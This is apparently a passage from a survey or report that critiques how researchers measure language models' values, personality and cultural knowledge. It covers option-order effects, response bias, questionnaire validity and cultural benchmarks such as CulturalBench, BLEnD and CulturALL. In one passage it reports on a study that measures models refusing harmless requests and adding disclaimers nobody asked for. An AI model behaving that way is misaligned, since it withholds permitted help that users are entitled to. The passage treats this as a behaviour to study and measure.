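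Option order still affects newer models' answers. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral concerns (the first version of the MFQ). They then counted how many answers stayed the same after changes that should make no difference. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. But when they reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism statements, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism statements. A model would produce similar results if it kept choosing the same position in the list regardless of what the option there meant.

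Surveys of cultural values have the same problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 international survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A model could therefore appear closer to German than to Turkish opinion because of how the researcher listed the options.

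Two of Khan and colleagues' other experiments are less convincing. In one, models rated job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, and the ratings changed when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. But people in those roles might reasonably prefer different letters. In the other, they used country prompting and found that the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries were from each other. But they seem to have compared single answers with national averages, as Pourdavood did, and many real Germans would also be far from the German average. With a prompt optimised on real survey answers, the ratio fell to 1.94, so the first prompt caused much of the gap.

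In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o did show such a ranking when it had to prefer one country's lives to another's, but when a neutral option was added, it chose that option every time. The claim that GPT-4o values some lives more should therefore specify that this happens when the model cannot decline to choose. The ranking may still be meaningful, since a person might also claim to have no preference and still lean one way when forced.

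*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared four question formats on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one example, GPT-4o played a 52-year-old man from Berlin and rated the importance of God in his life as 6 out of 10. When the scale was reversed, it answered 8, which is a 3 on the original scale. The other two formats replaced the scale with a statement such as "Abortion is always justifiable". One required the model to take a clear stance, and the other let it respond freely. GPT-4o then converted these replies into survey answers.

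Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a culture better when they can answer freely. Their scores give partial credit for near misses, with 100 as a perfect match to the World Values Survey. Averaged over the five models, the scores for English prompts are:

| Country | Original scale | Reversed scale | Clear stance | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
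| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| All three | 67 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

The advantage of free replies is only about three points and comes mostly from the United States. With ten questions per country, that difference is too small to rely on. It is much clearer that the scores are unstable, although this doesn't show in the averages. Reversing the scale cut GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh from 85 to 62 and raised Mistral Large 2's from 57 to 76. The results for prompts in Bengali are unusable because most of the published scores repeat the English ones, shifted by one column.

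Newer models are also sensitive to how a question is framed. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Naming a country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to those of people there. Asking how people in the country would answer worked best for three of the four models. Telling the model to play a person from the country, or telling it that the user was from there, worked less well or less consistently.

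### Agreement with a statement and its opposite

Good questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions. In a neuroticism test, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues used such pairs to split each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias, which is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. On a scale from 1 to 5, with F as the average answer to the forward statements (such as the one about worry) and R as the average answer to the reversed ones, the formulas are:

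- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
- bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Four invented respondents show how this works:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Among respondents like the two people, a high F goes with a low R, so the correlation is negative, while among respondents like the two models it is positive. Across the Big Five, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in data from 20,993 real people and from 0.61 to 0.81 in 56 models. If r is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the systematic differences between respondents, which is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

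The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the content of any one model's answers. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally calm, the models would hardly differ in calmness, and even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. The sample consists mainly of open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude models tested in spring 2026, were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that of people on openness and extraversion.

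The same study shows why high internal consistency is poor evidence that a test works on models. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk measures with different shares of reversed statements or choices. When all or nearly all of a measure's items pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider very good. The answers had almost no internal consistency when the two directions were balanced. A model that tends to pick high numbers will agree with ten statements about anxiety, and its answers will look like a consistent trait.

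The damage may be smaller for cultural research. If a model tends to choose high numbers both when answering as a Korean and when answering as an American, the bias cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. But the bias might change with the language or the persona, and Meyer and colleagues tested only default answers. Researchers could check this by scoring the forward and reversed statements separately, because a real shift in the trait would move the two sets of answers in opposite directions.

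### Flattering answers and missing factors

Reversed statements do not detect a tendency to choose answers that sound good. A model that answers 1 to "I worry about things" and 5 to "I keep my cool" has a bias of zero by the formula above and a low neuroticism score, but it may only be giving the answers that sound best. If all models do this equally, their ranking is unaffected, but any comparison with people is wrong. The high scores of GPT-4's simulated Americans and Koreans may be an example of this tendency.

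The missing five-factor structure is harder to interpret. Factor analysis identifies groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, and it usually finds five in people's answers to a Big Five test. Jung and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of models, one by Peereboom's team and one by Sühr's, in which the groups were arbitrary. This suggests that "agreeableness" may not be a useful summary of how a model answers. But factor analysis needs a sample of individuals who differ, and nobody has settled what would count as such a sample for models. Repeated runs of one model don't qualify, and a set of different models is small and includes some that are closely related. If nearly all answers are also flattering, they vary too little to reveal any groups.

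### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Jung and colleagues first checked whether scores on the questionnaires correlated in models as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and the two other expected correlations also appeared (0.43 and −0.37). With 17 models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.49 to be significant on an ordinary two-sided test, so these results are only mild support.

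They then compared each questionnaire with a task:

- For sexism, the models wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and a program counted stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black. The score was the difference in the neighbourhoods' economic and social conditions.
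- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a particular moral concern.

The questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour on the tasks. For racism, larger models within a family tended to score better on the questionnaire but show a wider gap in their recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger trained caution, while an ordinary request for a letter does not.

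The housing result is the most persuasive of these because the task measures an unequal outcome directly. The letters are weaker evidence. The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, contains "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter that praises "her work" scores as more stereotyped than one that praises "his work". If the program used the list as published, part of the sexism score only measures how often a model uses pronouns. Some of the dilemmas also have little to do with the questionnaire. One of the questionnaire's purity statements is about chastity, while a purity dilemma is about whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower.

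Perhaps human questionnaires fail because they ask about the wrong traits. Contreras tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent groups, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. About half of the direct statements were reversed, so a simple response bias is less likely than usual to explain this consistency.

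Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
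| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about which models were cautious or bold, but the questionnaire barely predicted their ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's answers scored it as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded. Because the human ratings are noisy, the highest possible correlation is between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, but the average correlation was far lower, at 0.09. Even the result for verbosity is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes zero and the questionnaire score barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

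The result for guardedness is less clear than it looks in the table. Contreras also counted phrases typical of refusals, and questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.39 with this count, though the confidence interval just included zero. Contreras set the count aside because human raters tended to see models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. That is a sensible reason to distrust the count, but it might equally be a reason to recheck the ratings. Only four prompts were written to invite caution, so neither measure covers much behaviour.

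Contreras asked about the same tendencies in direct statements and in short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). A scenario test like CulturalPersonas may therefore not measure the same traits as the older questionnaires. The responsiveness scores also agreed much better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason for caution when using one model to score another, as many researchers do.

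### The case for using questionnaires

Some researchers have found that questionnaires work on models. The best-known study, first published by Serapio-García and colleagues in 2023, reported reliable and valid personality scores for larger instruction-tuned models. According to Jung and colleagues, the test passed for 8 of 18 models. *MindShift* (2025) reports similar success with the MMPI, a long questionnaire that psychologists use to assess mental health. Most models had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, close to the human figure. When the researchers strongly pushed a large instruction-tuned model towards a trait, the score rose as expected in 98% to 100% of cases.

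These results conflict with the negative ones less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Serapio-García and colleagues added descriptions of many different people to the prompt, so that one model produced a whole sample of respondents. A capable model that reads about a shy person will give shy answers to most of the statements, so answers across the sample will correlate as they do in people. This shows that the model can play a described character consistently, which is useful for simulating survey respondents, but not that it has a personality of its own when nobody describes one. Jung and colleagues add that the results may depend on the chosen descriptions.

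Comparisons between models may also be more stable than individual scores. The benchmark *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. The models' rankings agreed better than chance in every comparison across roles, subjects, languages (English and Russian, for eleven of the models) and randomness settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, though some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places.

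The scores themselves averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the models judged someone else's behaviour, and 0.57 when they acted for a user. Didenko and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of the role, but each role had its own scenarios, so the scenarios' content may also have contributed.

The stable ranking may reflect the order of the answer options rather than the models' values. The order was fixed, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a text analysis could identify the secular or freedom-oriented answer, that answer came second. A model that favours the second option would rank high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to rerun part of the test with the order swapped. They also have no human answers to the scenarios, so a score of 0.80 cannot be used to place a model near any country.

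### The dispute over invariance

Human surveys often lack measurement invariance, so demanding it of models may seem unfair. Didenko and colleagues cite Sokolov's analysis of the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions about personal freedom and equality. Sokolov found that only the part about personal choices, such as abortion and divorce, measured the same thing across countries. Rudnev (2016) reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that an attempt to test a related index failed because the countries' answers differed too much in structure.

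Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) reject the test itself, arguing in *Non-invariance?* that much of the apparent failure is an arithmetic artifact. The standard test checks whether answers to different questions are related in the same way in every country. But when most answers sit at one end of a scale, as Egyptian answers on abortion do, they have little room to vary together with answers to other questions. Answers on abortion and divorce may then look less related in Egypt than in the Netherlands, even if Egyptians and Dutch people understand both questions in the same way.

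Welzel instead proposes checking whether a country's score relates to other things as theory predicts. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that scholars discard measures with strong "external linkages" because the questions are not internally consistent.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The two sides disagree partly about what an index is. In the usual view, an underlying value causes people's answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel's side treats the index more like a cost-of-living index, which adds up rent and food whether or not their prices move together. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical justification for this view and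 ignores the difficulty of validating such an index. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their position and offer a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. Such a proof can show that some findings of non-invariance are false alarms, but not that all of them are, because people in some countries may really understand a question differently.

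Welzel's argument is a partial defence of models. Their answers also cluster near one end of the scale, so a missing five-factor structure may partly be an arithmetical effect. But Welzel judges questionnaires by whether scores relate to things outside them, and the models did worst on this in the studies by Jung and colleagues and by Contreras. Someone who accepts his case for human surveys has no reason to extend it to models until their scores predict something outside the questionnaire.

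### Which uses of a score survive

It is safe to describe a model's outputs if the conditions are included. For example, "Claude Sonnet 4 gave homosexuality 10 out of 10 when told to pick a number" is a fact about that model and that prompt. A model's estimates of how other people would answer are also open to fewer of these objections, because researchers can check them against human data without assuming that the model has any trait. The PNAS study of 48 countries used such estimates, although option order and wording could still affect them.

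Researchers can defensibly compare models, or one model's answers for two countries, if they vary the option order, balance the direction of the statements and show that the difference is larger than the changes caused by format. Few of the cultural studies do all three. GYROval suggests that broad rankings might hold under these checks, but differences between mid-ranked models probably would not.

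The evidence is against using a questionnaire alone to predict a model's behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives fair housing advice to Black users can ask it for housing advice, with little extra effort. A questionnaire could still help, but someone would first have to show, for each behaviour, that its scores predict it.

Calling a model agreeable in the sense that a person is agreeable requires stronger evidence than any other use of its scores. The scores would have to stay stable when the format changes, reversed statements would have to get opposite answers, and the model would have to behave agreeably in situations that do not look like a test. No study here meets all of these conditions. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions, since questionnaires written for people may be unable to detect them. In Contreras's data,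 people and AI judges who read what the models wrote to users agreed to some extent about which models were more cautious.

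## Factual tests of cultural knowledge and the case against relying on them

Unlike personality questionnaires, factual tests do not assume that a model has any traits. Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues, for example, so a model's answer about this custom can be marked right or wrong. By 2026, the best systems answered nearly all the questions on one such test correctly in multiple-choice form. Models score much lower when they have to answer in their own words or use the facts in a realistic task. Critics also argue that even a perfect score would show little about what customs mean to the people who follow them.

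### How a factual item is made and scored

The seat question comes from Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, a set of 1,696 English questions about 45 countries and regions. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. People described customs from their own culture, and an AI helper turned each description into a question with four options.
2. The writers tried their questions on a model and revised them to make them harder.
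3. Five other people from the country marked every option they considered correct.
4. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer.

In the Easy version, the model picks one of the four options. In the Hard version, it gets the options one at a time and labels each true or false, and the answer counts as correct only if all four labels are right. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored highest of the 29 models tested, with 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard. The human score was 92.4%.

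The gap between the versions is partly due to the options in the Easy version, which give away some of the answers. Chiu and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the question and chose the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The rest of the gap may be largely due to the other version's requirement that all four options be judged correctly. A model that judges each option correctly 88.5% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 61% of the time (0.885⁴). The 88.5% is itself less impressive than it sounds, since answering "false" every time gets 75% of the judgements right on questions with one true option.

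The human score is a doubtful baseline. It is the same for both versions, which suggests that Chiu and colleagues calculated it once, from the same votes that set the answer key. If so, it measures how often people agreed with the majority of a group that included them, and the four-out-of-five rule guarantees a high score.

Some questions have more than one correct answer. For example, Chinese people use both chopsticks and spoons every day. In the Hard version, the models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on the 142 questions with several. People scored only 6.1 points lower on the questions with several. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on the most typical answer. This is about as close as a factual test comes to detecting a stereotype.

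The other widely used test is *BLEnD* (2024), a set of questions about everyday life, such as when people have dinner or what schoolchildren eat as a snack. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and place for a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 7*. The top systems got about 98% of the original multiple-choice questions right, but those questions have been public since 2024, and some models may have been trained on them. On the new short-answer questions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5%, and no ranked team beat it. Its scores ranged from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic.

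The remaining 40% were not all false statements. Ousidhoum and colleagues told the native speakers who supplied the answers that none was objectively right or wrong, but the scoring program accepts a reply only if it matches one of those answers, allowing for differences in spelling and word endings. The researchers chose strict matching because two answers can be close in meaning and still differ culturally, like a croissant and a slice of cake for breakfast. But a model that puts dinner at 20:30 gets no credit if the native speakers said 20:00. *TARAZ* (2026) scored Persian answers to BLEnD questions by its own method, and Claude Opus 4.1 got between 76.3% (family) and 89.6% (holidays and leisure). The model, the questions and the scoring all differ from those in the competition, so the higher scores don't show that models had improved.

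The direction of a question also affects scores. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested 12 models that can process images and found that they did worse when asked to name the region for a given custom than when asked to name the custom for a given region. Someone who associates a snack with a country should be able to answer in both directions.

### Does a factual score predict anything else?

Factual test items usually name the country, but users often don't. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often had the right local information and used it when the prompt stated the cultural context, but failed to use it when the prompt's language was the only clue. The gap between the two kinds of prompt was more than 10% for most of the models. A model that scores well on questions about Singapore may therefore seldom apply that knowledge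 when helping a Singaporean user.

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge through realistic tasks. One question in Chinese requires a model to work out which festival falls in late August, remember its customs, and choose flowers with a suitable meaning. The test has 2,610 such items in 14 languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 44.48% with web search. Without search it scored 37.89%, close to GPT-5 (37.59%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.70%). All three models date from 2025.

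The gap between 44% and o1's 89.6% on CulturalBench doesn't show that models know facts but cannot apply them, because Lin and colleagues selected their items for difficulty. They tried each draft on three models from 2024, asked people to make it harder if more than one model solved it, and finally dropped every item that all 15 tested configurations got right. One way to make an item harder was to replace a familiar name with an obscure one, such as Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. A model can fail that item simply because it has never learned about the trail.

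The results suggest that missing facts explain some of the failures. Web search raised Gemini's score by 6.6 points, while more reasoning without search raised GPT-5's score only from 37.2% to 37.6%. Researchers would have to test the same model on the plain facts behind each scenario to measure how often it can state a fact but fails to apply it. CulturALL is also a static test, since every item has a short, fixed answer.

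Scores also depend on the language of the question. GPT-4.1 did better on questions about France in French than in English (78.6% against 67.4%), but much worse on questions about Ireland in Irish than in English (41% against 60%). In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) propose that a local language may give a model better access to local knowledge, but that most models understand English better.

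They tried to separate the effects in roughly 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13 languages. Each model answered general questions and culture-specific questions, both in English and in the local language. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, the researchers converted the results into ability scores with a Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

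For each set of questions, they then subtracted the model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. The gap on general questions measures language skill. Subtracting it from the gap on cultural questions should leave the local language's advantage in access to local knowledge.

| Language | Gap on general questions | Gap on cultural questions | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
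| Chinese | −0.44 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| French | −0.37 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Telugu and Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, a gap of −1.22 lowers its chance in the local language to 23%, and a gap of −0.27 lowers it to 43%. So the models did worse in Telugu and Nepali on both sets, but the drop was much smaller on the cultural one. The knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. On this evidence, a model's poor score in Nepali may be due more to its weak grasp of the language than to a lack of knowledge about Nepal.

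Translation could also explain a positive knowledge advantage. The general questions come from a test first written in English, while the cultural ones come from local sources, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate them into English. The original wording was therefore in English for the general questions and in the local language for the cultural ones. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, or if models saw the originals in training, the knowledge advantage will be positive even without any special access to local knowledge. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces the problem. A better control would be general questions first written in Chinese or Nepali.

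Zhang and colleagues' study still casts doubt on one of CulturalBench's findings. Chiu and colleagues report that Chinese and French models knew no more about their home regions than GPT-4o did, but they tested the models only in English. Zhang and colleagues found that models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates improved more than other models when questioned in their home language.

### Knowing how facts fit together

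The position paper *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that models need more than stored facts, because they will have users from unfamiliar cultures and because cultures keep changing. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea by testing whether eight models capture the pattern of similarities among 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion and currency.

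MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from a university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives each possible answer. They then compare these probabilities to map which countries the model treats as alike. The effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns the map contains, from one if all countries had the same answers to 170 if no two countries shared any. The spectral gap ratio is high when countries broadly agree.

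Currency should have many patterns and little overlap, while religion should have few patterns, with countries falling into separate blocks. The researchers expect food to have many patterns but also clusters of similar countries, because neighbours share ingredients and dishes. All eight models instead treated food much like currency, as if each country had a distinct cuisine. Larger models did not do reliably better, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter version beat its 70-billion-parameter version.

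The human data support this conclusion less than they seem to. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they too placed national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end. Their ranking measures how much people think countries differ, not whether Thai food resembles Lao food more than Polish food. The claim that models miss the clusters therefore rests on the researchers' own account of cuisine, which is plausible.

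*CulturalMenuBench* (2026) provides some independent support from newer models. GPT-5 scored highest on this test of reasoning about food, with 57.1% at high reasoning effort, compared with 25% for chance. If models knew how cuisines relate, their wrong answers should often name a related cuisine. Depending on the model, 10% to 22% of wrong answers did, compared with 18% expected from random guessing.

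The ICML researchers also tested whether their measure predicts anything useful. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with simulated users. GPT-4o played the users, based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which did well on the new measure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which do well on older factual tests. This is the most direct evidence here that factual scores can be misleading. But with only six models from a few families, almost any other difference between Llama and Gemma would predict the result equally well. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and shallow, whichever model suggested them.

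### The wink and the cockfight

Much of the criticism of factual tests borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. If someone's eyelid closes and opens quickly, it may be a twitch, a wink to a friend, or a parody of somebody else's wink. A thin description records only the movement, which is the same in all three cases, while a thick description also includes what the person was doing and how others would take it.

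The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description a method for studying culture. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells its best-known example, his account of cockfights in Bali. Two birds with metal spurs fight until one dies, and men bet on the result. Some owners stake a large part of a year's income at even odds on a clearly weaker bird, which looks foolish if the aim is to win money. Geertz argued that the bets express loyalty and protect a man's standing, so refusing a bad bet could hurt him more than losing it.

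A model could correctly answer factual questions about what the birds wear at a Balinese cockfight or who may attend, and still advise a Balinese man never to bet on the weaker bird. Adding Geertz's explanation to the answer options would not solve the problem, because his essay is famous and a model that has read it can repeat that the bets are about status. Testing interpretation requires a case that nobody has already explained, such as a bet at a village event that no anthropologist has visited.

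### The critics and their evidence

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied how people judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. They recruited 37 people, 15 in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts, such as one for a picture of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore, and commented alone on the resulting images. They then discussed images in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

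According to a later paper by Oh and colleagues, accuracy was only one of many things participants looked for in an image. They also considered whether an iconic element was missing and whether the cultural symbols belonged together. What they wanted depended on their social position and on how others talk about their culture, and their views developed in discussion. They used their own experience to read social meanings that a list of visible objects would leave out.

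These findings are good evidence that one accuracy score misses much of what people care about. But a study that invites open comments and then hours of discussion is likely to produce many criteria, whatever the subject. The findings don't show that thin scores lead developers to choose the wrong model. To show that, someone would have to rate the same models by accuracy and by these criteria, and find that the rankings differ. The study also concerns images, and people may object to different things in a written answer about a wedding than in a picture of one.

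*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to language models. It objects both to treating culture as trivia and to treating all other tests as culturally neutral. Even writing an email can depend on culture, since in Korea a message to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A chatbot that praises a user's "good question" in Korean may sound awkward even when its grammar is correct. The paper also criticizes questionnaires about values, and cites Khan and colleagues' results on question format.

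Their paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often such failures occur or whether users mind them. But the Korean email shows a failure that CulturalBench cannot detect. A model could answer every question about Korean etiquette correctly and still open the email the American way if the request didn't mention etiquette.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 tests and sorts them by whether they treat culture as knowledge, as preferences, as something people perform in a situation, or as a source of bias. Most of the prominent tests treat it as knowledge or preferences. The faults the paper lists include using samples that favour Western city dwellers, treating countries as cultures, and treating a few annotators as representative of everyone.

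The selection of the 20 tests is less systematic than it may appear. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose them by hand, put BLEnD in two categories, and included CoCo-LM, which is a method for training language models, not a test of culture. Still, CulturalBench is a good example of their point about annotators. Five people represent Bangladesh in it, and the recruitment platform had fewer than 30 active Bangladeshis.

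AlKhamissi and colleagues also want tests to record disagreement as data. CulturalBench instead discards questions that people disagree on. Of the more than 3,000 questions that reached the final check, its makers kept the 1,696 on which at least four of five people agreed. When they re-examined some of the rejected British questions, they found Welsh customs that people in England didn't know. Other rejected questions may have concerned customs that people within a country dispute, where a model that answers confidently could do the most harm.

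In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 general factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. They found 128 questions about Colombia, of which 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and traced those 117 to one contributor. Only 234 other questions concern the Global South. Colombia therefore accounts for over a third of the Global South questions, so counting the countries covered would make SimpleQA look more varied than it is.

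The audit's summary also overstates a finding when it says that every SimpleQA question requires checking in English-language archives. That would be a score of 2 on the audit's own scale, but every question scored 1, meaning that the sources are mainly English but alternatives exist. Spanish records presumably exist for most Colombian towns. The more persuasive argument is about which questions the test's rules allow. The rules demand one written, stable answer, which suits a town's founding date but not the history of the people who lived there before the town, and adding more countries would not change that.

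### Four complaints in one word

Critics who call a test static may mean any of four things, which apply to some kinds of test in this field more than others.

| Complaint | Trivia tests | Moral surveys | Personality scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is factual | Yes | No, they record attitudes | Partly, in the norms behind the scenes |
| Only one answer is correct | Usually | Only if scored against an average | No, but each answer has a fixed trait level |
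| There is no interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Culture is frozen in time | Yes | Yes, between surveys | Yes |

The criticism of factual tests does not apply to moral surveys, because respondents give judgements. Even when a researcher asks a model to estimate those judgements, the correct answer is a fact about people's attitudes, which is closer to what the critics want tested than a fact such as the name of a national dish.

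Treating one answer as correct is a more serious problem for moral surveys. Pothugunta and Lalor, in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), applied a method from anthropology to World Values Survey questions from ten countries. The method estimates a group's shared answers and scores each person's "competence" by agreement with them. This makes sense for trivia, because someone who disagrees with everyone about what children eat is probably mistaken, but an Egyptian who accepts abortion is not ignorant of Egyptian culture. Pothugunta and Lalor found that models often showed either no coherent consensus or far more agreement than people do. A model with too much agreement could score well against the national average while leaving out everyone who dissents, though Wasserstein distance would reveal the problem.

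In personality scenarios such as those in CulturalPersonas, no answer is wrong, but the test maker decides in advance how agreeable each one is. This scoring assumes that everyone in the country would read an answer the same way. One Brazilian might find a public apology warm, for example, while another might find it insincere.

All three kinds of test lack interaction, so they don't show whether a model notices that it has misunderstood, asks where the user lives, or changes its tone after an awkward reply. The recipe experiment did allow questions, but a model played the user.

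Factual answers about a culture can go out of date. Croatia's currency was the kuna until the end of 2022, and moral opinions shift too. New surveys and corrected answer keys can deal with such changes. AlKhamissi and colleagues object more deeply that people constantly remake a culture by living in it, so even regularly updated keys would only be a series of snapshots. A recent snapshot is enough for a user who wants to know how to pay in Zagreb, but it is less useful to a couple whose families disagree about whether an old wedding custom still matters.

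### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are easy to run once the answer key exists, and every model gets the same questions. This let Chiu and colleagues compare 29 models and show that OpenAI's models improved from 34.5% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 60.4% (GPT-4o) on the Hard version. They also found that the models they compared averaged 57.9% on North America and 37.8% on the Middle East. A workshop in Lahore could find faults that these averages don't show, but it couldn't establish that a model is weaker on one region than another.

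Reading the answers to fixed questions can also reveal more than the score does. Oh and colleagues mention that models answering BLEnD's questions kept naming seblak, a spicy local dish, whenever a question was about West Java. The accuracy score didn't show this pattern, but the researchers could see it because they had asked many models the same questions.

Interpretation also needs facts. A person who doesn't know that white lanterns are used at funerals cannot work out why they upset a guest from Taipei. Qadri and colleagues accept this and want thick evaluation alongside thin evaluation. They cite the anthropologist John Jackson, who values thin description as a starting point for research, and Annelise Riles, who doubts that thick description suits practices spread across many countries.

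So a low factual score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low will probably mishandle situations that depend on the customs it doesn't know, unless the score comes from strict matching or weak skills in the language. A high score shows that the model knows the customs, but it resolves almost none of the critics' concerns.

### Can thick evaluation be scored?

The obvious obstacle is the number of people and hours required. Qadri and colleagues needed about 12 people per country for four-hour workshops. Covering CulturalBench's 45 countries and regions at that rate would take about 550 people and 2,200 hours of their time, before counting the individual tasks or the local partners who recruited everyone. Comments on one model's images also can't be reused to test the next model, as an answer key can. Full anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, and Schmer-Galunder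 herself calls it impractical for this purpose.

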